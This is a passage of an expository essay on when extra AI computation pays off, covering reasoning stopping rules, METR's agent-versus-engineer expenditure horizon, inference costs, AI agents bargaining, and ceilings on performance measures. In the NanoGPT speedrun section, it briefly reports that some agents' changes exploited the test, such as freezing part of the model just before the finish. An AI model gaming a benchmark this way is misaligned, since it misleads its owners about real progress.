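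A practical stopping rule has to rely on signs that the model has finished. One kind of rule determines, before the model starts, whether a question needs reasoning. A second sets a limit for each question, and a third monitors the reasoning to determine when to end it. Guan and colleagues found that the third kind has the most potential because it can respond to how a particular attempt is going, but every method they tested fell short of the best possible results for its kind.

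In practice, early stopping mostly saves computation. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending a model's reasoning once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the reasoning's length by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Zhou, Rong and Lin tried 44 versions of existing and new stopping rules on their smaller model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

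Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that stopping a model's reasoning at signs of hesitation or changing answers kept 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computing. On AIME, that would mean losing about 1.7 percentage points. If the saving is relative to the 12,000 tokens at which accuracy peaked, stopping early would save about half a cent per problem at $1 per million tokens. It would then be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth less than about 29 cents.

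Another experiment by Zhou, Rong and Lin shows how a stopping rule can go wrong. At 90 points where their small model had a right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning claiming that it had made a mistake and giving a wrong answer. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it usually identified the error and gave the right answer 94% of the time, about as often as without the false hint.

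This suggests that training a model to doubt itself less could remove useful corrections along with harmful ones. *Know When to Stop* tries to avoid this by discouraging only the second thoughts that lead to wrong answers. Stronger models may need less help deciding when to stop. The studies of abandoned answers and stopping rules used open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best. In Zhou, Rong and Lin's study, the one model from 2026 abandoned right answers in only 1.9% of its attempts, and its accuracy on unfinished problems rose as it kept reasoning.

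## AI agents and human engineers on the same budget

A company that wants a faster program can pay an engineer to work on it or pay for the computing an AI agent uses to do the same job. In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, proposed comparing the two with a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

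Suppose an engineer makes a program 1% faster for every $1,000 of work. An agent makes it 2% faster for its first $500 but needs another $2,500 to add a third percentage point. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, where its total gain equals what the engineer would have achieved for the same money. The company should still switch to the engineer after the first $500, because when to stop depends on what the next dollar would buy. The other $2,500 buys only 1% from the agent but 2.5% from the engineer, so switching makes the program about 4.5% faster in total.

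The horizon exists only if an agent's gains shrink faster than a human's. If agents do better at every budget, the two curves never cross and there is no horizon. In a later survey of such measures, METR (2026) suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score with an agent and with a human, which works even when the curves don't cross.

### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

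Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, while a human is slower but can reach the whole tree. Sending the robot round again achieves little because few low apples are left.

In their model, λ is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. The amounts spent on humans and on the agent are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. The share still undiscovered is:

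λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers improvements that either can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find. If λ × r_A is greater than r_H, it is best to start with the agent and switch to humans once spending on the agent reaches:

x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H))

Suppose an agent can reach 20% of the improvements. Suppose also that each $1,000 of human work finds about 1% of all remaining improvements, while each $1,000 of agent work finds about 10% of the remaining ones within its reach. The company should spend about $8,100 on the agent, which finds 11.1% of all the improvements. Another $8,100 would find a further 6.9% of the improvements if spent on humans, but only 4.9% if spent on the agent.

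Cunningham and Shetty conclude that each new AI model should bring a one-off jump in progress, after which humans continue at the same proportional rate as before. Their model leaves out the help agents give to human researchers and the human discoveries that open up new improvements for agents to find.

### Six agents in a training race

METR tested its measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100 GPUs, which are chips used for AI. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

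Some of these records relied on much deeper ideas than others. Cunningham and Shetty give the example of Muon, a training method that a human contributor developed for the speedrun. It cut the time by 21%, and developers of far larger models later adopted it. An AI system's contribution, which replaced slow loops in the code with faster library calls, saved about 1.2%.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because the model's figures for the six records were too low. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

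METR then ran six AI models, each starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own reasoning and on GPU time. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that were fast only by chance. METR therefore retimed the apparent improvements. All the progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

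A horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of an engineer's time. Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated that agents could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work. The 22-hour figure may be lower partly because the March record already included some improvements by AI, so earlier agents had found some of the easy ones.

Only part of the speed-up was useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas and praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some other changes exploited the test, for instance by freezing part of the model just before the finish. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up. They made the run 0.9% faster, an improvement that would take about $2,250 of human work.

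The horizons also depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, as METR's own comparison shows.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work were 2.5 times cheaper, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall by 96%, putting it behind GPT-5.5, though METR calls its method fairly robust. The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over 18 records. That is about 28 hours a record, more than the average of 24 hours that each of the six records took.

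The table also shows that the agents stalled. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% by the time it had spent $3,300, and the rest of its budget added only about 0.1%. A human could have done that for about $300.

### What the test leaves out

Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The agents had continuous access to 32 GPUs and probably used them wastefully. The two contributors each spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

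A more efficient set-up would save money without raising the horizon much. If Opus 4.8 can't get beyond a 1.5% speed-up, its horizon can't exceed $3,750, which is what human engineers spend to get the same gain, even if its reasoning and experiments are free. An agent has to find improvements it currently misses to raise the horizon further.

METR ran each model once, so luck could have affected the models' ranking. It also tested only agents working without human help. A human who chooses when to use an agent might do better than either alone, though METR points to earlier research in which people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

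The models in the test are no longer the best available. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-3, where models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. A similar improvement in finding new ideas could greatly raise the expenditure horizon, but METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 list no repeat of the speedrun test with newer models.

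### Will AI's thinking stay expensive?

Whether agents replace engineers also depends on how the cost of the agents' reasoning changes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress in AI has added a cost that users pay each time they run a model. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but longer reasoning makes every use of the model more expensive.

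Ord's main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times as much computing per answer, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer. Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they had started with so little, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon. That would leave longer, more expensive outputs as the main way to use more computing.

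Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. The April 2025 model used 43 million tokens, and the December model used 5 million. Each token cost more by December, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

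Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and training methods have probably improved since. But Epoch AI acknowledges its own estimate may be too optimistic. Companies cut costs partly by training small models to imitate large ones, and the small ones tend to do better on standard tests than on other work.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both sides. They calculated the cost of running whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025, so their figures include the cost of newer models' longer reasoning. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year, while the cost of running the best model rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Ord and Epoch AI are therefore partly describing different things. A company pays the falling price if it only needs last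 year's performance, but the rising one if it needs to match rivals who use the best models.

The evidence is weakest for engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 suitable data points. Their best estimate was that costs fell nearly fivefold a year, but the data were consistent with anything from a small rise to a 32-fold fall.

A larger bill can also mean that an agent is doing more work. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a human would charge. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, an agent that spends $3 on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task costs 3% as much as the engineer both times. If the agent instead spends $24 on the one-hour task to improve its chance of success, it costs 24% as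 much. Only spending more on the same task brings the agent closer to costing more than the engineer.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, but he illustrates this with invented data. The NanoGPT runs were expensive relative to human work. A full $10,000 run that produced a 1.5% speed-up would cost 2.7 times as much as the same improvement by humans.

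### When to stop paying a cheaper agent

In the apple-picking example, a fall in price lowers the cost of a given amount of agent work, but the agent can still reach only 20% of the improvements, and human costs stay the same.

| Cost of agent work | Best spend on the agent | Improvements it finds | Human cost of finding as many | Saving | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the original | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
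| Original | $8,100 | 11.1% | $11,800 | $3,700 | $18,400 |
| One tenth | $3,200 | 19.2% | $21,300 | $18,100 | $22,300 |
| One hundredth | $550 | 19.9% | $22,200 | $21,700 | $22,300 |

At twice the original cost, the agent isn't worth using. At the original cost, it is worth spending up to $8,100 on it. If the cost falls tenfold, that limit drops to $3,200, which buys four times as much work as $8,100 did before and finds nearly every improvement the agent can find. The best amount to spend falls because the agent runs out of improvements to find. In the $100 task, the lone worker kept spending the same amount as computing became cheaper, because more computing always raised the chance of success a little.

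The expenditure horizon hardly changes after the first tenfold fall in cost, because cheaper work doesn't enable the model to reach the other 80% of improvements. A better model would make much more difference. If it could reach 40% of the improvements at the original cost, its horizon would be about $51,000, and the company should spend $17,900 on it before switching to humans.

These figures assume that all the agent's costs fall at the same rate. In the NanoGPT runs, most of the money went on experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by only about 1.3 times a year. Suppose experiments make up 80% of an agent's original costs. If the cost of reasoning falls by a factor of ten in a year and the cost of experiments by a factor of 1.3, the total falls by only 36%. The company would then save about $7,500 by using the agent, compared with $18,100 if all costs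 had fallen by a factor of ten. To save much more, it would need an agent that could make the same progress with fewer experiments.

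## AI agents bargaining with each other

Companies have begun to leave price negotiations to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses them for smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. The value of a better agent in a negotiation depends on who is on the other side, whereas an agent that speeds up a program has no opponent.

A better agent can help its owner by creating value or by capturing it. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used bike and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any sale between those prices creates $40 of value, called the surplus, because the bike goes to someone who values it $40 more. The price determines how they split the surplus. At $65, the seller gets $25 and the buyer gets $15. The seller's agent creates value if it finds a buyer when a worse agent would have found none. If it only raises the price from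 $55 to $65, it takes $10 from the buyer.

### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy or sell, at what prices, and how to negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend and haggled with the others on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employee it represented.

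Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

When selling the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku, and when buying it, Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so these differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

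The two effects nearly cancel when both sides have the better model. If the effects are additive, two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. As in the $100 contest, the advantage disappears when both sides have it.

People with Opus also completed 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in fewer than six per market. Opus agents may have found some deals that Haiku agents would have missed, but they may also have beaten Haiku agents to the same items. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the other three markets' average of about 199. This is weak evidence because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it gives no sign that better agents increased the total number of deals.

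Items offered by Opus were 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.057). Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining sold items for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices, and they paid no less as buyers. The main price estimates cover only the deals that agents chose to make, so if Opus was better at picking promising deals, they overstate how well it haggles.

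Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They were slightly but not significantly more satisfied with Opus's deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. But these participants saw their results from all four markets side by side. In a real market, people would see only one result, so a disadvantage would be even harder to notice.

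### Larger models against smaller ones

Earlier experiments also found that stronger models get better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested agents haggling over real products, from electronics to houses. Among six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Weaker models were also matched against DeepSeek-R1. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the weaker models got about 9.5% less when selling and paid about 2% more when buying. For a seller whose goods cost 80% of their price, getting 9.5% less means losing nearly half the profit.

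Better prices didn't always mean higher earnings. An agent that holds out for a larger share of the surplus can lose the deal and get none of it. OpenAI's o3 was the best overall at moving prices in its favour, but it completed fewer deals than average as a seller, and GPT-4.1 earned the largest total profit.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that the gap between strong and weak models grew when prices came from real products on Amazon. With those prices, the range acceptable to both sides was typically only 1.3% as wide as the public price range. Strong models seemed to use the product's usual price to find it. When the range is that narrow, much of the benefit of a better agent probably comes from reaching a deal at all.

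In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but their evidence is weak. They had four small OpenAI models haggle over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models settled at $225,000. But each model was bargaining with itself, so a price of $225,000 could mean it was a very good buyer or a very bad seller.

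### Separating the size of the surplus from the split

Liang and Xu's study of 9,840 negotiations makes it easier to separate creating value from capturing it. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer sells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity, q, and a total payment, T. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Their expected profits are:

retailer's profit = 60 × expected sales − T

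manufacturer's profit = T − 30 × q

These add up to 60 × expected sales − 30 × q. The payment cancels out, so the size of the surplus depends on the quantity, and the payment only divides it. If demand averages 80 units, the best order is 80, which creates a surplus of about $2,160. An order of 60, close to the average opening offer from manufacturers' agents, would create only about $1,795.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first bargained with copies of themselves. Liang and Xu grouped them into three levels of capability.

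| Level | Share of possible surplus created | Contracts that lost one side money | Average rounds to agree | Share of surplus left after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 65.3% |

Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from two older models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B. A company could avoid most of these losses without paying for a better model, because a simple program can check whether a contract is profitable.

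The flagships' advantage disappears in the last column because they took longer to agree. In the experiment, each round of delay cost a side 10% to 60% of its profit. AI agents can finish a round in seconds, so few real companies would lose that much. The second column is therefore probably a better guide to the value that models create.

Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2 bargain with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

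| Buyer | GPT-5-mini as seller | GPT-5.2 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The stronger model captured more in both roles, as in Project Deal. Switching to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share of the surplus by about 10 percentage points against the weaker seller but only 3 against the stronger one. If both sides switch, the buyer's share changes by only 4 points. The two sides together still gain from upgrading, because the surplus rises from 94.0% to 98.2% of the maximum, which is worth about $65 on an average order.

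### A strong model that sells badly

The stronger model's advantage was less consistent between providers. The next table shows how each company's flagship did against the other two.

| Model | Surplus created when bargaining with itself | Share captured as buyer | Share captured as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 99.8% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 98.7% | 60% | 27% |

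Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but was by far the weakest seller. When selling, it tended to reply to offers by adding a margin to its costs, whereas Gemini opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. A company might therefore do best with different models for buying and selling.

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts who captures the surplus better than its capability does. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The order stayed the same when agents could exchange only numbers, so it doesn't depend on persuasive language. But the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% across Alibaba's three models, and only one model from each provider bargained with the others, so Qwen3-Max's poor selling may be a weakness of that model rather than of Alibaba's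 models in general. Capability may still matter between providers, since Gemini 3 Pro created and captured the most surplus.

Other results are easy to misread because the models bargained with themselves, so a more capable buyer also faced a more capable seller. When the retail price was $120, GPT-4o mini earned an average of $2,782 as a buyer, counting failed and loss-making deals, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. Liang and Xu infer that a more capable buyer doesn't always earn more, but GPT-4o mini may have earned more because it faced a weaker seller. In another test, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 agree sooner but didn't significantly change the split. Both sides had the extra reasoning, so any bargaining advantage from it would have cancelled out.

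### Patience as a setting

The split depended more on a number in the prompt than on the model's level. Liang and Xu told each agent what fraction of its profit it would keep after each round of delay, and gave it the other side's figure too. A patience of 0.9 means losing 10% a round, and 0.4 means losing 60%. In a theory of bargaining that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, where both sides know everything and can bargain indefinitely, the side that makes the first offer gets:

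(1 − other side's patience) / (1 − own patience × other side's patience)

A buyer with a patience of 0.9 who makes the first offer to a seller with a patience of 0.4 should get 0.6 / 0.64, or 94% of the surplus, because the seller would lose so much by waiting. Being more patient than the seller also helped the AI buyers, but by less than predicted. They got 71% on average with these settings and 40% when the settings were reversed.

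Liang and Xu's analysis, which left out the provider, explained only 15% of the total variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation, and the model's level for 8%.

Owners can choose this number freely, whatever they really lose from delay. When the real loss per round was 30%, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt put it at only 10%. But the experiment also gave the false figure to the buyer, who had no reason to doubt it. As with commitments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on what the other side believes, and a real buyer might not believe a seller who claims to be patient.

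### Knowing what the other side wants

Negotiators can also create value by trading concessions. A car dealer who knows a buyer badly wants a long warranty can offer one in exchange for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents do this. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Scores ranged from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal deal.

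| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The agents understood the lists and identified the right priorities early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained from having the list.

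The scores cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides, giving only the seller a list lowers their combined score from about 0.95 to 0.87. But each row covers only 100 negotiations, so the higher failure rate could be due to chance.

Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made agents name a concession and a demand before each offer. This made the deals no more efficient, and among informed agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. The experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, so today's best models may make better use of the information they have.

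### Is the better agent worth its price?

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 4.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, five times as much as Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's account of Project Deal doesn't give the number of tokens per deal. If an agent reads 100,000 and writes 5,000, Opus costs about 50 cents more than Haiku and gains its owner about $2.50, so the upgrade is worthwhile unless a deal takes about five times as many tokens. If the gain is always about 12% of the item's price, the upgrade is worthwhile at the assumed token count for items priced above about $4.

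By late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Opus now costs 40 times as much as Haiku, but the extra cost in the example is still about 49 cents. The decision depends on that difference rather than the price ratio, and on how much better Opus 5.5 bargains than Haiku 5.5, which Project Deal was too early to measure.

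The upgrade is harder to justify for the buyer and seller together. If each pays 50 cents more for Opus, the sale price rises by about 23 cents and together they are $1 worse off, unless the better agents also create more value. The studies didn't measure whether hard bargaining harms later dealings. One Anthropic employee asked for a friendly agent because the other traders were coworkers.

Anthropic also didn't put a dollar value on what participants gained from their trades. Forty-six percent said they would pay for a similar service, which suggests that the agents created some value. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. More deals like that would leave an owner worse off, even if the agent negotiated good prices.

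## Which environments reward extra intelligence

A better bargaining agent mostly moves money from one side to the other, whereas a better chess program wins more games and better research can lead to discoveries that benefit everyone. The table compares all nine cases.

| Case | What thinking costs | What it buys | Reliable feedback? | Ceiling? | Do rivals cancel the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
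| Laboratory breeding | Smaller guts, weaker larvae, shorter lives | Better choices, survival near a predator | Only if experience predicts what is best | Yes, always choosing correctly | Rarely, except in competition for mates |
| Wild animals | A constant supply of energy | Food in hard seasons, social skill | Usually, for food | On brain size, because feeding time is limited | Not in finding food, but often in fighting over it |
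| Industrial research | Salaries and experiments | New products and knowledge | Yes, but slow | None known | Partly |
| Trading | Research and faster connections | Profit from knowing first | No, luck hides skill for years | Yes, an accurate price leaves nothing to earn | Almost entirely |
| Board games | Computing | Wins | Yes, fast and exact | Yes, perfect play | Yes, if they buy as much computing |
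| Strategic games | Reasoning and memory | Better predictions of other players | Only if opponents' behaviour recurs | Yes, the best reply to the others | Often, and everyone can end up worse off |
| Language-model reasoning | Tokens | Correct answers | Only if something can check the answer | Yes, 100% correct | There are no rivals |
| AI agents and engineers | Tokens and experiments | Faster software | Yes, but noisy and open to cheating | Yes, the improvements within the agent's reach | No |
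| AI bargaining | Tokens | Better prices, more deals | No, owners rarely see what another agent would have got | Yes, the surplus | Yes for prices, no for the size of the surplus |

Extra thinking tends to help a lot when the thinker can quickly find out whether they were right, as in board games and programming tasks with automatic tests. But the AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun could time every change they made and still stalled, because timing showed which ideas worked but didn't produce new ones. Fund managers, by contrast, can earn a lot through skill even though it takes years to tell skill from luck.

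Intelligence also tends to be worthwhile when the best choice keeps changing but past experience still helps identify it. This was true for most of the fruit flies that evolved to learn, and for players who could use what they knew about an opponent in new games. Grouse are an exception, since they survive unpredictable winters with very small brains.

An advantage that rivals can also buy usually cancels out, as with faster trading connections. Industrial research is a partial exception, because companies also learn from their rivals' discoveries.

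Chess has a ceiling on performance and rivals who can cancel a player's gains, yet extra computing wins games across a huge range of skill. Extra thinking can therefore still help when performance has a ceiling. How much it helps depends on how far away the ceiling is and on how we measure success.

### How a ceiling closes the gap

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two hypothetical AI developers. One always has $1,000 to train a model. The other starts with $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective.

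Their measure of performance was loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × computing^(−0.155)

No amount of computing brings the loss below 1.7, because text is never completely predictable. The formula gives these results:

| Years | Growing budget | Loss with growing budget | Loss with $1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
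| 3 | $45,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. By year 20, the richer developer would have to spend roughly a year of world economic output to get an advantage of 0.01.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that the gap between a richer and a poorer developer eventually disappears on any bounded measure that rises smoothly with computing. The proof assumes that both developers' computing grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling. If hardware and algorithms stopped improving, or the richer developer kept every improvement secret, a poorer developer on a fixed budget would never catch up.

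On an unbounded measure of performance, the gap between two developers can last forever. Suppose one developer's computing power grows tenfold a year and another's grows 100-fold, so after t years they have 10^t and 100^t units. If performance is the logarithm of computing power, their scores are t and 2t, and the gap widens every year. If performance is the logarithm of that logarithm, which grows extremely slowly, the gap stays at about 0.3. Fogelson and colleagues showed that, under a mild technical condition, the gap on an unbounded measure closes only if performance grows more slowly than this double logarithm.

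### One skill, two measures

The same improvement can look tiny on a bounded measure and huge on an unbounded one. On a long task that a single mistake ruins, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to calculate the length of task that a model completes half the time:

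number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the length of a task that can be completed half the time rises from about 69 steps to about 693. Another tenfold cut would add just 0.09 percentage points of accuracy and extend the task to about 6,900 steps.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues gave real models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model that answered without reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. One cause was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5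 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

Training a model to complete longer tasks can also take a lot of computing. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate through training alone takes roughly 90 times as much computing. At that rate, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would take about 3 million times as much. Even when a measure has no upper limit, improving on it can take more computing than the improvement is worth.

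Fogelson and colleagues use a simplified projection to show that the gap between two AI models depends on how it is measured. The projection draws on METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete, counted in human working time. The two models start level, but the one on a small budget follows the same path as the leading model at about 55% of the speed. After five years, the leading model completes 87% of four-hour tasks and the other completes 41%. After ten years, the figures are nearly 100% and 92%, so the gap on these tasks has narrowed. But the gap in the length of task each model can complete with a 50% success rate has widened. The leading model's tasks are about 15 times as long as the other's after five years and more than 200 times as long after ten.

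Which measure matters depends on how someone will use the model. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours will eventually see little difference between the two models, while the difference will grow for one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. Similarly, chess engines keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a better engine.

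When the payoff depends on relative performance, a small gap on a bounded measure can still decide the outcome. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a model that scores 99.1% wins it over one that scores 99.0%. But if the test is noisy enough, the better model has only slightly more than an even chance of winning. Gundlach and colleagues add that opponents can look for situations a weaker system handles badly, so that system may lose more often than a small average difference suggests.

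### Why precision buys so little foresight

Prediction has a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. The derivation in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) starts from this growth:

error after t days = starting error × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one we can tolerate. Solving for t gives:

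useful forecast time = (1 / λ) × ln(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Each tenfold cut in the starting error extends a forecast by ln(10) / λ days, where λ is the exponential growth rate of the error per day. If errors double every day and a half, that is about five days. A forecast that now fails after 10 days would last about 15 days with ten times the precision, 20 with 100 times and 25 with 1,000 times.

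*Predictability: a way to characterize Complexity* warns that this formula is too simple for real systems, partly because λ is an average and errors don't stay tiny. The formula seems too optimistic for weather. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran one of the world's best weather models many times from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasts were useful for about 10 days when the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, and for 3 to 5 days longer when they were a tenth as large. Shrinking the errors much further would add perhaps only hours or minutes.

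Their explanation is that new errors keep arising from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. They fitted the results with this equation, where E is the error as a fraction of its maximum:

growth of E per day = (a × E + b) × (1 − E)

The term a × E produces the familiar exponential growth, but it is close to zero when E is tiny. Because b is constant however small E is, even a nearly perfect forecast soon develops an error, which then grows exponentially.

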